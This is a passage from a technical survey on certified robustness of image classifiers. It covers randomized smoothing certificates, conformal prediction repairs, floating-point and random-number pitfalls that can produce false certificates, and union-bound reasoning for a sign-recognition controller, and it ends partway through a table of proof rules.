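
| Certificate | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi bound on retained shares | 892 | 713 | 381 |
| Joint probabilities | 725 | 417 | 0 |
| No filter | 948 | 814 | 529 |

Knowing the geometry of the filter helps a lot. From the same votes, the Rényi bound certifies 167 more images than the joint probabilities at radius 0.2 and hundreds more at 0.5. Ordinary smoothing without a filter still does best, although this filter runs before the network and so saves network runs on rejected copies. Even with the same number of network runs as the filtered vote, ordinary smoothing certified 945 images at 0.2 and 522 at 0.5.

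They also tried nine confidence thresholds for the *AuditVotes* network, including zero, which keeps every vote. Zero gave the highest certified accuracy under the valid calculation on 1,000 development images, and this result held on the other 9,000 test images. A network trained with the filter in mind might do better.

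## From single inputs to the inputs met in operation

A certificate shows that g gives the same class everywhere near one input. A proof that a car brakes for stop signs also needs that class to be the true label, and it needs the disturbance to stay within the radius, including for signs that the car has not met yet. Let x be the clean input and x̃ the input that the program receives. If the program certified x in advance and now runs PREDICT on x̃, it returns a wrong label only if at least one of these premises fails:

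| Premise | Bound on its failure probability |
|---|---|
| g labels x correctly | e_label |
| x̃ lies within the certified radius of x | e_norm |
| The certificate for x is true | α_c |
| PREDICT returns g(x̃) or abstains | α_p |

By the union bound, the probability of a wrong label is at most e_label + e_norm + α_c + α_p. (The program that certifies inputs on arrival has a single α in place of the last two terms.) A designer can make α_c and α_p tiny by drawing more votes, but this does not reduce e_label or e_norm, which will usually dominate the sum.

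### Testing whether g is right

When the clean input is a stored reference, a person can look at it and confirm the class. The label premise then needs no statistics, and e_label covers only human mistakes.

A program that certifies inputs on arrival never sees the clean input, and nobody has labelled it. The evidence has to come from a test set of N labelled inputs, drawn independently from the distribution that the system will meet. Suppose PREDICT returns the true label for all of them. If it failed on a random input with probability u, it would get N in a row right with probability (1 − u)^N, which is at most exp(−uN). This upper limit falls to δ when

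u = ln(1/δ)/N.

So with confidence 1 − δ, the failure rate is at most ln(1/δ)/N. (In this section, δ is the probability that a test gives a wrong bound, not a change to the input.) CERTIFY's bound for unanimous votes uses the same reasoning.

The test measures PREDICT, but the premise is about g. When g mislabels an input, PREDICT returns the true label with probability at most α_p, so almost all of g's errors appear in the test as wrong labels or abstentions. Dividing the bound by 1 − α_p accounts for the errors that the test misses.

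At δ = 0.001, a test of 10,000 inputs with no failures gives an upper bound of about 0.0007 on the failure rate. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 6.9 million labelled inputs, again with no failures. The bound for N inputs rises with the number of failures, from 6.9/N with none to about 9.2/N with one and 16.5/N with five. ImageNet classifiers fail far more often than this, since PREDICT with 10,000 votes returned a wrong label for 30 percent of the images. A safety argument needs a much easier task, such as telling one kind of sign from everything else.

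A designer can also test correctness and stability together by measuring the share of test images for which CERTIFY returns the right label and a large enough radius. Cohen and colleagues call this share the approximate certified accuracy. Their correction for false certificates, which lowered it from 49 to 48 percent on ImageNet, turns it into a statement about g.

The corrected figure still describes only the 500 images in the test set. A claim about future images has to allow for the luck of the draw as well. Let v be the probability that, for a random input, g gives the true label everywhere within distance r, and let s be the probability that CERTIFY reports this. CERTIFY reports it wrongly with probability at most α, so s ≤ v + α(1 − v), which gives

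v ≥ (s − α)/(1 − α).

If CERTIFY succeeded on 245 of 500 images, a rate of 0.49, the Clopper–Pearson bound shows with confidence 0.999 that s is at least 0.42, and v is then also at least 0.42. Having only 500 images therefore lowers the bound by about seven percentage points, far more than the votes do.

This gives a premise for inputs that have no stored reference. The designer certifies a test set before deployment, and the deployed program runs only PREDICT. An attacker who moves a random input by less than r can obtain a wrong label with probability at most 1 − v + α_p. The attacker may choose the perturbation after seeing the input, because v covers the whole ball around it. On ImageNet at r = 0.5 the bound is 0.58, which is too high to be useful, but if 10,000 test inputs all passed, 1 − v would fall to about 0.0007.

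These bounds assume that the test inputs are independent and come from the distribution met in operation. Road data easily violate both assumptions, and the confidence level δ does not account for either violation. Ten thousand frames from ten drives provide far less evidence than ten thousand separate encounters, because consecutive frames show the same sign in the same light. If a country introduces a new sign design after the test, the result does not apply to signs of that design.

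### Keeping the disturbance inside the radius

The theorem takes the distance between x and x̃ as given, so evidence for e_norm has to come from knowledge of how inputs reach the program and what can alter them on the way.

For random sensor noise, this is a matter of measurement. Independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s on each of d values has a length very close to s√d. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so √d is 388, and a radius of 1.16 allows a standard deviation of about 0.76 brightness levels out of 255. Noise of 0.7 levels would practically always stay inside the radius, and noise of 0.8 levels would practically always leave it. (Noise outside the radius need not change g's class, but the certificate no longer rules it out.)

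An attacker's perturbations have no standard deviation to measure. If the program has a stored reference, it can compute the distance from x̃ to the reference and reject anything too far away, which reduces e_norm to zero. But if the reference is certified and x̃ is within its radius, the program can return the reference's class without running the network. Without a reference, the program can't check the distance, because the clean input is unknown.

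*Position* raises several objections to treating certificates as security, and most of them concern this premise. The first is that a certificate does not distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones, since an input that an attacker has already pushed into the wrong class can also have a certified radius. The paper's extreme case is a classifier that returns the same class everywhere with an expectation of 0.75. With σ = 0.5, smoothing would certify every input at a radius of about 0.34, even though nearly all the labels could be wrong. Attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii because they often lie near a boundary, but the paper calls this a heuristic without theoretical support.

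This objection is serious for certificates computed on inputs as they arrive, but minor for those computed in advance at a reference input that someone has checked. If an attacker changes an input by more than r, the program can return a wrong label with a true certificate, and the error can't be detected from the output.

A second objection concerns the choice of distance. The paper proves that an attacker limited in a different norm can escape a certified ball. A Euclidean radius R guarantees only R/√d against an attacker who may change every value by the same amount. For R = 1.16, that is less than one brightness level. Euclidean distance suits rotations and translations even less well. If a camera moves so that an image shifts by one pixel, the picture looks the same to a person, but a sharp black-and-white edge 100 pixels tall changes 300 colour values from one extreme to the other,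 a distance of about 17.

The paper also warns that certificates can help attackers by showing them where adversarial examples cannot be, and it recommends limiting access to trusted users. This knowledge is harmless if an attacker is confined to the certified ball, but it saves some searching for an attacker who can go outside it.

The paper considers two replies. The first is that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement, and the second is that certificates are currently tools for technical users and can be made easier to use later. It responds that the word "guarantee" encourages users to drop other protections, and that people without the technical background will overestimate their protection. Stating the norm bound as a separate premise addresses the complaint about presentation, since readers can then see what the proof assumes, but evidence for that premise is still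 lacking. For a camera on a public road, it is hard to see what would justify a small e_norm in Euclidean distance against a deliberate attacker.

### A statistical guarantee that left out the sampling error

Researchers have also used smoothing within conformal prediction, but the proof left out the sampling error. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one and guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. A car could use it by braking whenever the set contains "stop sign".

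Conformal prediction works with any score S(x, y) that is low when label y suits input x, such as the common choice of 1 minus the probability that the network gives to y. The designer computes the true label's score for each of n calibration examples and sets a threshold τ near the top of these scores. For n = 999 and a permitted miss rate η of 0.1, τ is the 900th smallest score. For a new input, the program returns every label with a score of at most τ. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, its true-label score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it is at most τ with probability at least 0.9.

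An attacker who changes the new input breaks this argument, because its score no longer behaves like the others. In 2021 Gendler, Weng, Daniel and Romano proposed randomized smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP) as a defence. It replaces the score by its average over Gaussian noise,

S̄(x, y) = the mean of S(x + ε, y),

where S lies between 0 and 1. The shifted-probability bound also holds for averages of this kind, so an attack of length at most r can raise Φ⁻¹(S̄) by at most r/σ. RSCP therefore raises the threshold by r/σ on that scale. If the clean input's true label was below the old threshold, the attacked input's true label is below the new one, and coverage stays at 90 percent.

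This proof is correct for the exact average S̄. Nobody can compute S̄ for a neural network, so the program used an average over a limited number of noisy copies and made no allowance for the difference. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) identified this gap in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* and judged the guarantee invalid in practice, although the method had performed well in experiments. Romano had also helped develop the original method.

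One repair is to put a confidence bound around every sampled score, as CERTIFY does for vote counts. Because τ depends on the whole calibration set, all the bounds must then hold at once. Yan and colleagues calculate that, with 10,000 examples and a confidence of 0.999 for each, the probability of this is only about 0.00005 if the errors are independent. Stricter bounds for each example would solve the problem but would require wider margins or more samples.

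Their repair, RSCP+, uses the sampled average, Ŝ, as the score itself, so it doesn't need to bound the calibration scores. Each example gets its own independent noise, so the sampled scores of the calibration examples and of the clean new example are independent draws from one distribution. The ordinary conformal argument therefore applies to them exactly and accounts for the sampling randomness.

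What remains is to connect the clean new input x with the attacked input x̃. Let y be the true label and let N be the number of noisy copies. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of N values between 0 and 1 strays from its mean in one direction. Except with probability β, the distance is at most

b = √(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

(β is a failure index in the sense used for program statements.) The connection has three links:

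1. S̄(x, y) ≤ Ŝ(x, y) + b, except with probability β.
2. Φ⁻¹(S̄(x̃, y)) ≤ Φ⁻¹(S̄(x, y)) + r/σ, always.
3. Ŝ(x̃, y) − b ≤ S̄(x̃, y), except with probability β.

Chaining them gives, except with probability at most 2β,

Ŝ(x̃, y) − b ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x, y) + b) + r/σ).

The program cannot compute Ŝ(x, y), because it never sees the clean input, but it knows that this score is probably below τ. The designer calibrates τ at coverage 1 − η + 2β instead of 1 − η, so the clean score exceeds τ with probability at most η − 2β. The two Hoeffding terms use up the remaining 2β, and the total is η again. The program then returns every label k for which

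Ŝ(x̃, k) − b ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ + b) + r/σ).

With β = 0.001, adding 2β raises the calibration level only from 90 to 90.2 percent. The two margins b have a much larger effect. Yan and colleagues used 256 noisy copies, which makes b about 0.116, and r/σ was 0.5 on all three of their datasets. Under these settings, any τ above about 0.64 admits every label, since no score can exceed 1. If the score is 1 minus the true label's probability, this happens once the average probability of the true label is below 0.36 for about one calibration example in ten.

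In the experiments, the repaired method with the original scores always returned the full label set (10 labels on CIFAR-10, 100 on CIFAR-100 and 1,000 on ImageNet). The guarantee holds because the full set always contains the true label, but a car that used it would brake at every image. The missing term had hidden that 256 samples were too few to support a useful claim with those scores.

Yan and colleagues recovered useful sets by changing the scores. Raising the threshold admits many extra labels when many scores lie just above it, so they apply a transformation that leaves few scores there. It first replaces each score by its rank among 500 held-out examples, then applies a steep S-shaped function that pushes most values towards 0 or 1. The order of the scores does not change, so ordinary conformal prediction would return the same sets as before. The robust sets became much smaller:

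| Dataset | Labels | Original scores | Transformed scores | Best reported variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 21.96 | 18.30 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 94.66 | 59.12 |

The transformed column shows the better of two scores. On CIFAR-100, the further gain came from training the network with the whole procedure simulated in each batch. On ImageNet, it came from replacing Hoeffding's inequality with an empirical Bernstein bound, which gives a smaller margin when the sampled values vary little. Increasing the number of noisy copies from 256 to 4,096 also reduced the CIFAR-10 sets from 2.29 to 1.82 labels.

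Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, found a second mistake in the original paper, in a theorem about how much coverage ordinary conformal prediction keeps under attack. The theorem gave a lower bound on that coverage, which is a fixed number, but computed the bound from the calibration data, so the bound varies with the data and can be too high. The proof relied on a lemma that holds only for values fixed beforehand. A 2024 paper by Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski repeated the error.

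Massena and colleagues address this by drawing a separate evaluation set of m examples, much as CERTIFY draws a fresh second batch of votes. They count how many examples would keep their true label under the worst attack of a given size, then apply a binomial confidence bound to the count. Setting the failure probability of each bound to δ/(2m − 2) makes the result hold for every attack size at once. With m = 5,000 and δ = 0.0001, each bound has a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸.

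Prediction sets remained large on difficult data. Massena and colleagues tested CAS, a 2024 successor to RSCP, on ImageNet with 1,024 noisy copies of each image. At an attack size of only 0.02, its sets contained all 1,000 labels and took about 8 seconds per image to compute. Their own method, which needs no sampling and uses networks whose sensitivity has a known limit, returned 111 labels on average.

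### One noisy copy per input

A 2025 method by Zargarbashi and Bojchevski needs fewer noisy copies than its predecessors, and another 2025 method from the same group needs only one noisy copy of each calibration example and one of the test input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* extends the second method to its proxy certificate, the 51-run threshold program described earlier.

One copy suffices because the guarantee concerns an average over inputs, so nobody has to estimate a probability for any single input. Suppose the proxy approves noisy copies of x with probability p. An attack of length r can raise this to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). As a function of p this curve bends downwards, so by Jensen's inequality the average of its values over many inputs is at most its value at the average p. To keep the average under attack at 5 percent, it is enough to keep the average without attack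 at

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

For σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, this is 2.7 percent.

Approving an input does harm only if its label can flip, which is impossible if the full smoothing certificate holds at the clean input. The designer therefore runs the full certificate on n calibration images and counts the images that the certificate rejects but the proxy approves. The threshold is the lowest value for which (count + 1)/(n + 1) is at most 2.7 percent. With 500 images, that allows 12 such approvals. The calibration certificates can also be false, so the paper raises the guaranteed rate from 5 to 5.1 percent. They do not all need to be true, because a few false ones change an average only slightly.

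These are the results for 2,048 ImageNet images at r = 0.14, with the network of Cohen and colleagues:

| Method | Images certified or approved | False approvals | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing certificate | 70.06% | none counted | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 2.29% | 51 |
| Proxy, then full certificate if it rejects | 72.35% | 2.29% | 829 |

The third method approves 2.29 percentage points more images than the full certificate, which is exactly the rate of false approvals. The false-approval column therefore appears to include every approved image that the full certificate would have rejected, whether or not an attacker could flip its label, so actual harm may be rarer than this rate.

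The proxy's approval rate drops quickly as the radius grows. At r = 0.5 it approved 29 percent of the images, against 55 percent for the full certificate, and at 0.75 it approved none. The calibration formula rules out any approvals at 0.75 because the permitted average without attack is 0.08 percent, while with 500 images even a threshold that approves nothing has a corrected rate of 1/501, or 0.2 percent. A variant that draws thousands of noisy copies of each calibration image avoids this limit. With 20,000 copies and a vision transformer, it approved 39 percent of images at 0.75.

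The variant that needs the least computation uses the same noisy copy for the label and the approval, so it runs the network only once and needs no certificates during calibration. Its guarantee limits how often it approves a label that differs from the network's label for the noise-free input.

A safety proof that uses the 51-run version should add a term for the label. The proof is valid only if x̃ has the same label as x whenever the certificate holds at x. The exact smoothed classifier g meets this condition, but a majority of 50 votes can easily differ from g near the edge of the certified ball. RSCP's proof omitted a similar term.

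### When the attacker chooses the input

Smoothing certificates are pointwise. For any input, even one an attacker chose, the certificate is false with probability at most α. The proxy's guarantee and conformal coverage are marginal, so they limit a rate averaged over inputs drawn from a distribution.

A failure rate that averages 5 percent can be 100 percent for some inputs. If an attacker targets only a group that makes up a share π of all inputs, the failure rate inside that group can be as high as 0.05/π without the average exceeding 5 percent, so a group of 5 percent or less can fail every time. If ImageNet's 1,000 classes were equally common, the proxy could falsely approve every attacked image in 50 of them and still meet its guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* acknowledges that the risk can exceed the limit in rare classes, and assumes that the attacker does not control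 which clean inputs occur.

If clean inputs keep arriving from the calibration distribution and the attacker only chooses which of them to disturb, false approvals still make up at most 5 percent of all decisions in expectation, because the guarantee already assumes the worst perturbation of every input. This bound may be enough for someone auditing a large collection of images, but it does not help a driver approaching a particular stop sign that the attacker picked because the proxy fails on it. The bound no longer holds if the attacker can submit the same vulnerable image a thousand times.

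The difference matters when a proof combines several components. A judgement in the logic of Barthe and colleagues must hold from every starting state that satisfies its precondition, and that state includes the input. A marginal guarantee fits this form only if the program also draws the clean input from the calibration distribution. In a moving car, the next image depends on how the car steered and braked after the last one, so later inputs need not follow that distribution, even without an attacker.

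The guarantee also averages over calibration sets. Once a designer has chosen one set, the true rate is fixed and may exceed the guaranteed limit. In one experiment without any attack, the proxy falsely approved 5.79 percent of images against a limit of 5 percent. Testing the finished program on a fresh set, as Massena and colleagues do for coverage, bounds that program's own rate with a stated confidence.

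A proof that uses a pointwise certificate can still depend on an average over inputs. The term e_label is such an average when it comes from a test set, and an attacker who can choose the sign will choose one that g mislabels without any perturbation. The few systems that have stored references can avoid this if someone checks the reference by hand. For other systems, designers can test each condition separately, such as each type of sign in each kind of weather. With 50 conditions, 10,000 test inputs in each, no failures and a total δ of 0.001, the failure rate in every condition is at most ln(50/0.001)/10,000, or about 0.0011. This takes 500,000 labelled inputs and protects against an attacker who chooses the condition, but not against one who chooses the individual sign.

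## Arithmetic, random numbers and code

The smoothing theorem assumes real numbers, exactly Gaussian noise and independent draws. A computer stores numbers with limited precision and usually generates noise with a deterministic program. The error level α does not account for either difference, because it bounds only the probability that a correctly drawn sample is misleading.

### A false certificate caused by rounding

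Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a base network for which the standard routine certifies a radius of 1.26 around a point, although the smoothed classifier g assigns a different class to an input 0.8 away. The network takes a single number x, subtracts a = 210/255 (about 0.824), and adds a back. It returns class 1 if the result equals x and class 0 otherwise. In exact real arithmetic, it would always return class 1.

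A computer rounds after each step. Suppose, to keep the numbers short, that it keeps three significant digits and that the noise is 0.0317:

- At x = 0.824, the noisy copy is 0.8557, which rounds to 0.856. Subtracting 0.824 gives 0.032, and adding it back gives 0.856 again. The network returns class 1.
- At x = 0, the noisy copy is 0.0317. Subtracting 0.824 gives −0.7923, which rounds to −0.792, and adding 0.824 back gives 0.032. This differs from 0.0317, so the network returns class 0.

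The first copy had already lost its last digit when the program added the noise, so the test removed no more digits. The same thing happens on real hardware, which keeps seven or sixteen digits. With σ = 0.5, practically all of the 100,000 noisy copies of *a* got class 1. Voráček and Hein used Hoeffding's inequality to get a lower bound of 0.994 on the vote share, which gives a radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.994) ≈ 1.26. The Clopper–Pearson bound would have given a radius of 1.9. The point x = 0 is inside the certified radius, at a distance of 0.82 from *a*, but only 46 percent of its noisy copies got class 1, so g returns class 0 there. Drawing more votes or lowering α would not have exposed the error.

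The theorem's proof assumes that the noise clouds around x and x + δ overlap, and floating-point arithmetic breaks this assumption. The proof compares how likely a noisy copy is under each cloud. With real numbers, any copy that can come from one cloud can also come from the other. In floating-point arithmetic, adding noise to 0 can produce some numbers that adding noise to 0.824 cannot, and a base network can detect the difference. For images, the overlap almost disappears. Voráček and Hein consider a typical CIFAR-10 image and another image within two brightness levels of it at every position. They estimate that the second image can be chosen so that the probability that a noisy copy of the first could also have come from the second is only about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

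They used this to build a two-class classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The standard routine certified every image at a radius of 3, but each one had an adversarial example within distance 1. A supplier who knew the test images in advance could add such a detector to an ordinary network and obtain excellent certificates for them.

Rounding probably poses little risk to honest developers. On 500 CIFAR-10 images and several sets of ordinary trained networks, the shares of images certified by a sound procedure and the standard one differed by at most 1 percentage point at every radius. But a safety proof relies on the theorem because the theorem holds for any f, so the proof can't exclude networks that react to rounding.

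### Drawing the noise from coin flips

Rounding each noisy image to a coarser grid before passing it to the network removes the last digits, but Voráček and Hein point out that two problems remain. A value close to the boundary between two grid points can still be rounded to the wrong one, and they estimate that about 14 percent of noisy ImageNet copies contain at least one such value. The software that generates the Gaussian noise also introduces uncontrolled rounding errors.

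Their procedure avoids both problems by drawing the rounded noise directly. It applies to inputs that already lie on a grid, such as images with 256 brightness levels:

1. Treat the rounding as part of f. The base network now rounds each noisy value to the nearest multiple of 1/255, within wide limits, and then runs the original network. The theorem still applies because f can be any function.
2. Compute the probability of each rounded noise value. A shift of j brightness levels has probability Φ((j + ½)/(255σ)) − Φ((j − ½)/(255σ)).
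3. Add these probabilities up in arbitrary-precision arithmetic, multiply the running totals by 2⁶⁴, and round down. The result is a table of a few thousand whole numbers.
4. For each value in the image, flip 64 fair coins to get a whole number below 2⁶⁴, and find the interval of the table that contains it. The interval determines j.
5. Add j to the brightness level. Both are whole numbers, so the sum is exact.

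A number that falls exactly on the edge of an interval in step 4 could belong to either of two noise values. Across 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, the probability that this happens even once is below 4 × 10⁻⁶. That is small compared with α = 0.001 but would dominate a budget of 10⁻⁹, so the program checks for such numbers and does not count the affected vote in favour of the class it is certifying.

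This procedure gives the one-number example a radius of 0.6, which is a true certificate. The procedure also draws discrete noise, as the logic of Barthe and colleagues requires.

The cost depends on whether the program can reuse its noise. These are the seconds per image that Voráček and Hein measured:

| Images | Votes | Standard | Sound, noise shared by all images | Sound, fresh noise for each image |
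|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 9.82 | 9.87 | 31.70 |
| ImageNet | 10,000 | 8.65 | 8.67 | 129 |

A designer can share the noise when certifying a fixed list of images before deployment, because the union bound allows dependent errors. PREDICT needs fresh noise at run time, and at the ImageNet rate a call with 100 votes would take about 1.3 seconds instead of 0.09. A faster implementation would reduce this time. A second processor could also draw the noise before the image arrives, since the noise does not depend on the image, provided that the noise stays secret and the program uses it only once.

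Inputs that do not lie on a grid need an extra step. The program can round the input first and reduce the certified radius by the distance the input moved. For an input with 3,072 values and a grid spacing of 0.001, this distance is at most 0.028. A program that certifies a reference input and later runs PREDICT on another input has to subtract the rounding distances of both inputs.

### Rounding in the radius

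The other calculations that need care are the confidence bound p_A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Errors here are usually tiny, but Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) showed in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* that attackers can exploit them. Jin et al. started with two-class linear classifiers, for which the certified radius is the exact distance to the boundary. They moved each input almost exactly that far towards the boundary, then tried many neighbouring floating-point values of the perturbation.

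On random classifiers, the search found an adversarial example inside the computed radius about half of the time when the perturbation's length was also computed in floating point. With a guaranteed upper bound on the true length instead, the rate was about 5 percent. For classifiers trained to tell two handwritten digits apart, the highest rates were 23 percent with the floating-point length and 0.16 percent with the upper bound.

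Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not reliably fix the problem, because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues note that it is easy to construct a linear classifier with adversarial examples even 0.1 inside the computed radius. They recommend computing the radius with rounded interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower limit (rounded down) and an upper limit (rounded up) for every number, and reporting the lower limit of the radius. This reduced the attack's success rate on the random classifiers to zero.

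For smoothing, a program can confirm a claimed radius r without computing any inverse function. If k of n votes went to the class, it only has to check that

P(Bin(n, q) ≥ k) ≤ α, where q = Φ(r/σ).

This probability rises with q, so upper limits on q and on the probability make the check sound.

Jin and colleagues also reported attack success rates of up to 21 percent against smoothing on handwritten digits. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result and suspect sampling error. The attack tried up to 1,000 candidates per image and apparently accepted any that lost a plain majority vote, with no confidence test. The reported figures fit this explanation, since increasing the number of votes from 100 to 10,000 lowered the success rate from 21.1 to 4.8 percent at σ = 7 and from 8.8 to 0.4 percent at σ = 3. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates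 to α. Their result for linear classifiers is therefore much stronger evidence about rounding than their result for smoothing.

### Random numbers as a premise

The sound procedure assumes fair and independent coin flips. Software usually gets its random bits from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic program that expands a short starting value (the seed) into a long list of bits. Once the seed is known, every later vote is known too, so "with probability at least 1 − α" no longer describes the next call.

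For example, suppose PREDICT draws 11 votes at α = 0.001, so it returns a class only if all 11 agree. Suppose that at every input in some region, f returns A on 60 percent of noisy copies and B on the other 40 percent. Suppose also that the pattern of A and B is so fine that a slight change to the input changes which copies get B. With fresh noise, PREDICT returns B with probability 0.4¹¹, or about 1 in 24,000, which is well below α.

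An attacker who knows the 11 noise vectors can run the same votes offline on 100,000 slightly different inputs. If the results are roughly independent, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one input gets all 11 votes for B. The attacker can then submit such an input, and PREDICT will return B with certainty.

Keeping a fixed seed secret does not solve the problem. The program gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so an attacker who can observe its answers can find a bad input by trial and error and reuse it. Even without an attacker, a car's next image depends on the program's earlier answers, and therefore on the noise used to compute them. The noise for each call has to be unpredictable when the input is chosen, and the program should never reuse it.

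Voráček and Hein suggest a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no feasible test can distinguish from true coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. This is enough for PREDICT because g(x) is a single class for a fixed f and x, so checking whether PREDICT returned a different class is a test of the generator. If ε_gen is the largest advantage of any feasible test, PREDICT returns a wrong class with probability at most α_p + ε_gen. Nobody has proved a value of ε_gen for a practical generator, so the premise rests on the same kind of assumption as encryption.

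The seed must also be long enough. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a single bad seed has a probability of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is too high to support a claim that α is 10⁻¹⁵.

Common machine-learning software does not meet this standard by default. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) note in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* that PyTorch's random number generator is based on a cipher whose designers weakened it for speed.

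Dahiya and colleagues also studied an attacker who can tamper with the random number generator. In their tests on 500 CIFAR-10 images, small changes to the generator distorted certified radii, in the worst case making one 81 times too large. The smoothed classifier's accuracy stayed close to normal, so a developer who watched only accuracy would not have noticed. They report that the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards institute, also failed to detect the tampering with their default settings. Although these tests can expose a bad generator, passing them does not establish that a generator is good.

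A designer needs evidence about where the random number generator came from and who could have changed it. Cryptographic generators often combine hardware and software sources so that both have to fail before the output becomes predictable. The exclusive-or of two bit streams (1 where the bits differ, 0 where they match) is uniform if one stream is uniform and independent of the other.

### Changes to the network

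A stored certificate applies to one smoothed classifier, and so to one f and one σ. Here f is the function the deployed machine computes, including its rounding errors. Any weight update, however small, changes f and voids the certificate. Quantization, which stores weights or intermediate results with fewer bits, does the same.

Using different kernels can also void the certificate. Kernels are the low-level routines that carry out a network's arithmetic on a particular chip, and two kernels may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. The outputs usually give the same class, but the certificate does not guarantee this. Researchers have planted backdoors triggered by a change in summation order or precision. A designer who certifies on a data-centre processor and deploys on a car's processor should therefore check that the car's processor gives matching results, or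 run CERTIFY on it.

The theorem allows f to be random, so a certificate can still hold when some kernels add numbers in an order that varies from run to run. The vote share already averages over this variation. But each vote's randomness must be independent of the others' and follow the same distribution during certification and in operation. Voráček and Hein give the example of a network that returns class 0 for its first million calls and class 1 afterwards, which can easily get a false certificate. Layers that normalise across a batch are a more likely problem, because they make each vote depend on the other copies in the batch.

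Changing α_p, the fallback or the number of votes in PREDICT does not invalidate stored certificates. A program that certifies inputs as they arrive samples whichever network is running, so it has no stored certificates for a network update to invalidate. The test results behind e_label still go out of date when the network is updated.

A designer can sometimes carry a certificate over to an updated network f′ without repeating all the votes. Suppose f returns c on at least a fraction p_A of the noisy copies of x₀, and f′ disagrees with f on at most a fraction η of them. Then f′ returns c on at least p_A − η, and the new smoothed classifier has a certified radius of

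R′ = σΦ⁻¹(p_A − η).

To bound η, the designer fixes f′, draws fresh noise and runs both networks on the same noisy copies. If they agree on all 6,905 copies, η is at most 0.001, except with probability 0.001. In the worked example with p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, this bound lowers the radius from 1.163 to 1.145. The comparison takes about 13,800 network runs instead of 100,000, but the designer has to add its failure probability to α_c. The saving disappears if an update changes many votes, since η = 0.02 would reduce the radius to 0.94.

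### Proving the code correct

The routines may also contain ordinary programming errors. Some researchers have used machine-checked proofs to rule these out for Lipschitz-based certifiers, which work differently from smoothing. For each score other than the top one, such a certifier computes a limit on how fast the gap between the two can change with distance. It certifies a radius r if every gap at the input is larger than its limit times r.

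*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), by Tobler and colleagues, presents a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. It also describes a rounding error in an earlier certifier by other researchers, which computed L = 0 for a network with extremely small weights. L = 0 implies that no perturbation can change the class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey, describes a demonstration in which the earlier certifier certified 98.42 percent of the test images of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although a larger share had adversarial examples within that distance.

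The verified certifier does its own calculations with exact fractions, but its proof assumes that the network does too. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates caused by this assumption. For normally trained networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, one search found them at radii up to about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Another search, at the standard radii, found none among the test images. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same networks had false certificates at radii up to about 0.009.

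Murray then modified a digit classifier so that large internal values cancelled in real arithmetic but left rounding errors on a computer. Accuracy barely changed, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, a search found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. A similar modification of a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9 percent of those issued.

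Murray's repair subtracts a proven limit on the network's rounding error from each gap. It rejected every known false certificate, but on CIFAR-10 it reduced the share of certified images from 46.1 to 18.9 percent. Measurements from a higher-precision run before deployment raised the share to 33.0 percent. On five other networks, the repair without those measurements reduced the share by between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points. Rocq, a proof assistant, checked the theory, but a separate Python program without a machine-checked proof issues the certificates.

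Smoothing does not require a bound on the network's internal rounding errors, because the votes come from the network as it runs. A verified smoothing routine would need proofs of the theorem, the noise table, the vote count and the confidence bound. It would also need proofs that the program passes the drawn noise to f unchanged and that no vote affects a later one. None of this requires a model of the network's arithmetic, so the proof could stay the same size however large the network is.

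The issues in this section enter the failure bound as follows:

| Issue | Treatment in the bound |
|---|---|
| Rounding when the program draws and adds noise | Removed by the coin-flip procedure |
| Coin flips on the edge of an interval | Removed by the check, or a number below 4 × 10⁻⁹ per call with 100 votes on an ImageNet-sized image |
| Rounding in p_A and R | Removed by interval arithmetic |
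| Rounding inside the network | No term, if CERTIFY samples the deployed f |
| Fair, fresh and secret coin flips | Assumption, with ε_gen as its unproven size |
| Votes that do not affect each other | Assumption about the code and the network |
| An updated network | A new α_c, or the old α_c plus the error of the comparison |
| Correct code | Assumption, unless a machine-checked proof covers the program that runs |

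## Adding up the terms in a program proof

A car that classifies signs ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. Each decision can fail through sampling error, a bad fallback, a wrong label or an excessive disturbance. Barthe and colleagues' union bound logic, aHL, has one rule for each way of building a program from smaller parts. Each rule gives an upper bound on the larger program's probability of failure, so a designer can derive a bound for the whole hour from bounds on single instructions.

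### The rules and two axioms

These are the rules that a controller needs:

| Rule | What the prover already has | Index of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | From every state satisfying Pre, the random instruction violates Post with probability at most β | β |
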